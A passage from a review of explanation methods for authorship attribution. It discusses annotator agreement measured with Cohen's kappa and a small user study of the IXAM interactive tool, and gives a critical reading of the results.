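The annotators also agreed with each other more when they had the descriptions. Alshomary and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which two people gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they had answered independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It rose from 0.03 to 0.45. If people chose the three candidates equally often, $p_e$ is one third, and pairs went from agreeing on about 35% of the tasks to agreeing on 63%.

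The formula for kappa doesn't use the right answers, so two people who followed the same misleading description every time would have a kappa of 1 and an accuracy of zero. Rising agreement shows that the descriptions influenced people, and Alshomary and colleagues interpret it that way. Higher agreement could be a bad sign in a university, where two teachers who had read the same description might reach the same wrong conclusion and take each other's opinion as confirmation.

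### Letting the user explore the evidence

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that gives people more choice in what they look at. It shows the questioned author and the candidates as points on a map, among authors from a background collection. When a user zooms in on a region, the tool lists style features that the authors there share, such as frequent exclamations. It then highlights where each feature occurs in the texts, so the user can check whether a claimed similarity is there.

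Three graduate students familiar with authorship attribution tested IXAM in a verification task. Each judged whether ten predictions were right. They had fixed descriptions like those in the earlier study for the first five, and IXAM for the last five. In both sets, three predictions were right and two were wrong.

| | Fixed descriptions | IXAM |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions judged correctly | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
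| Average confidence when the prediction was right (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Average confidence when the prediction was wrong (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right nine times out of 15, so the students noticed most of the mistakes. They did so equally well with either display, though 15 answers are too few to rule out a large difference. The order was also fixed, and a researcher demonstrated IXAM to each student before they used it.

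Alshomary and colleagues treat the drop in confidence on wrong predictions as encouraging, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should make less sense. But the students were rating confidence in their own decisions. With the fixed descriptions, one student judged all five predictions correctly and rejected the two wrong ones with a confidence of 5, as a good checker should. With IXAM, the same student made one mistake and averaged a confidence of 3 on the wrong predictions. Lower confidence can usefully stop someone from accepting a wrong prediction, but it can also make them less sure of a correct decision to reject one.

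All three students found IXAM much more helpful than the fixed descriptions. They also agreed more on which style features were relevant, with an overlap of 38% compared with 3%. Neither result makes up for the lack of improvement in accuracy, but highlighting features in the text has a practical use that the study didn't measure, since a student accused on the basis of "frequent exclamations" could count them.
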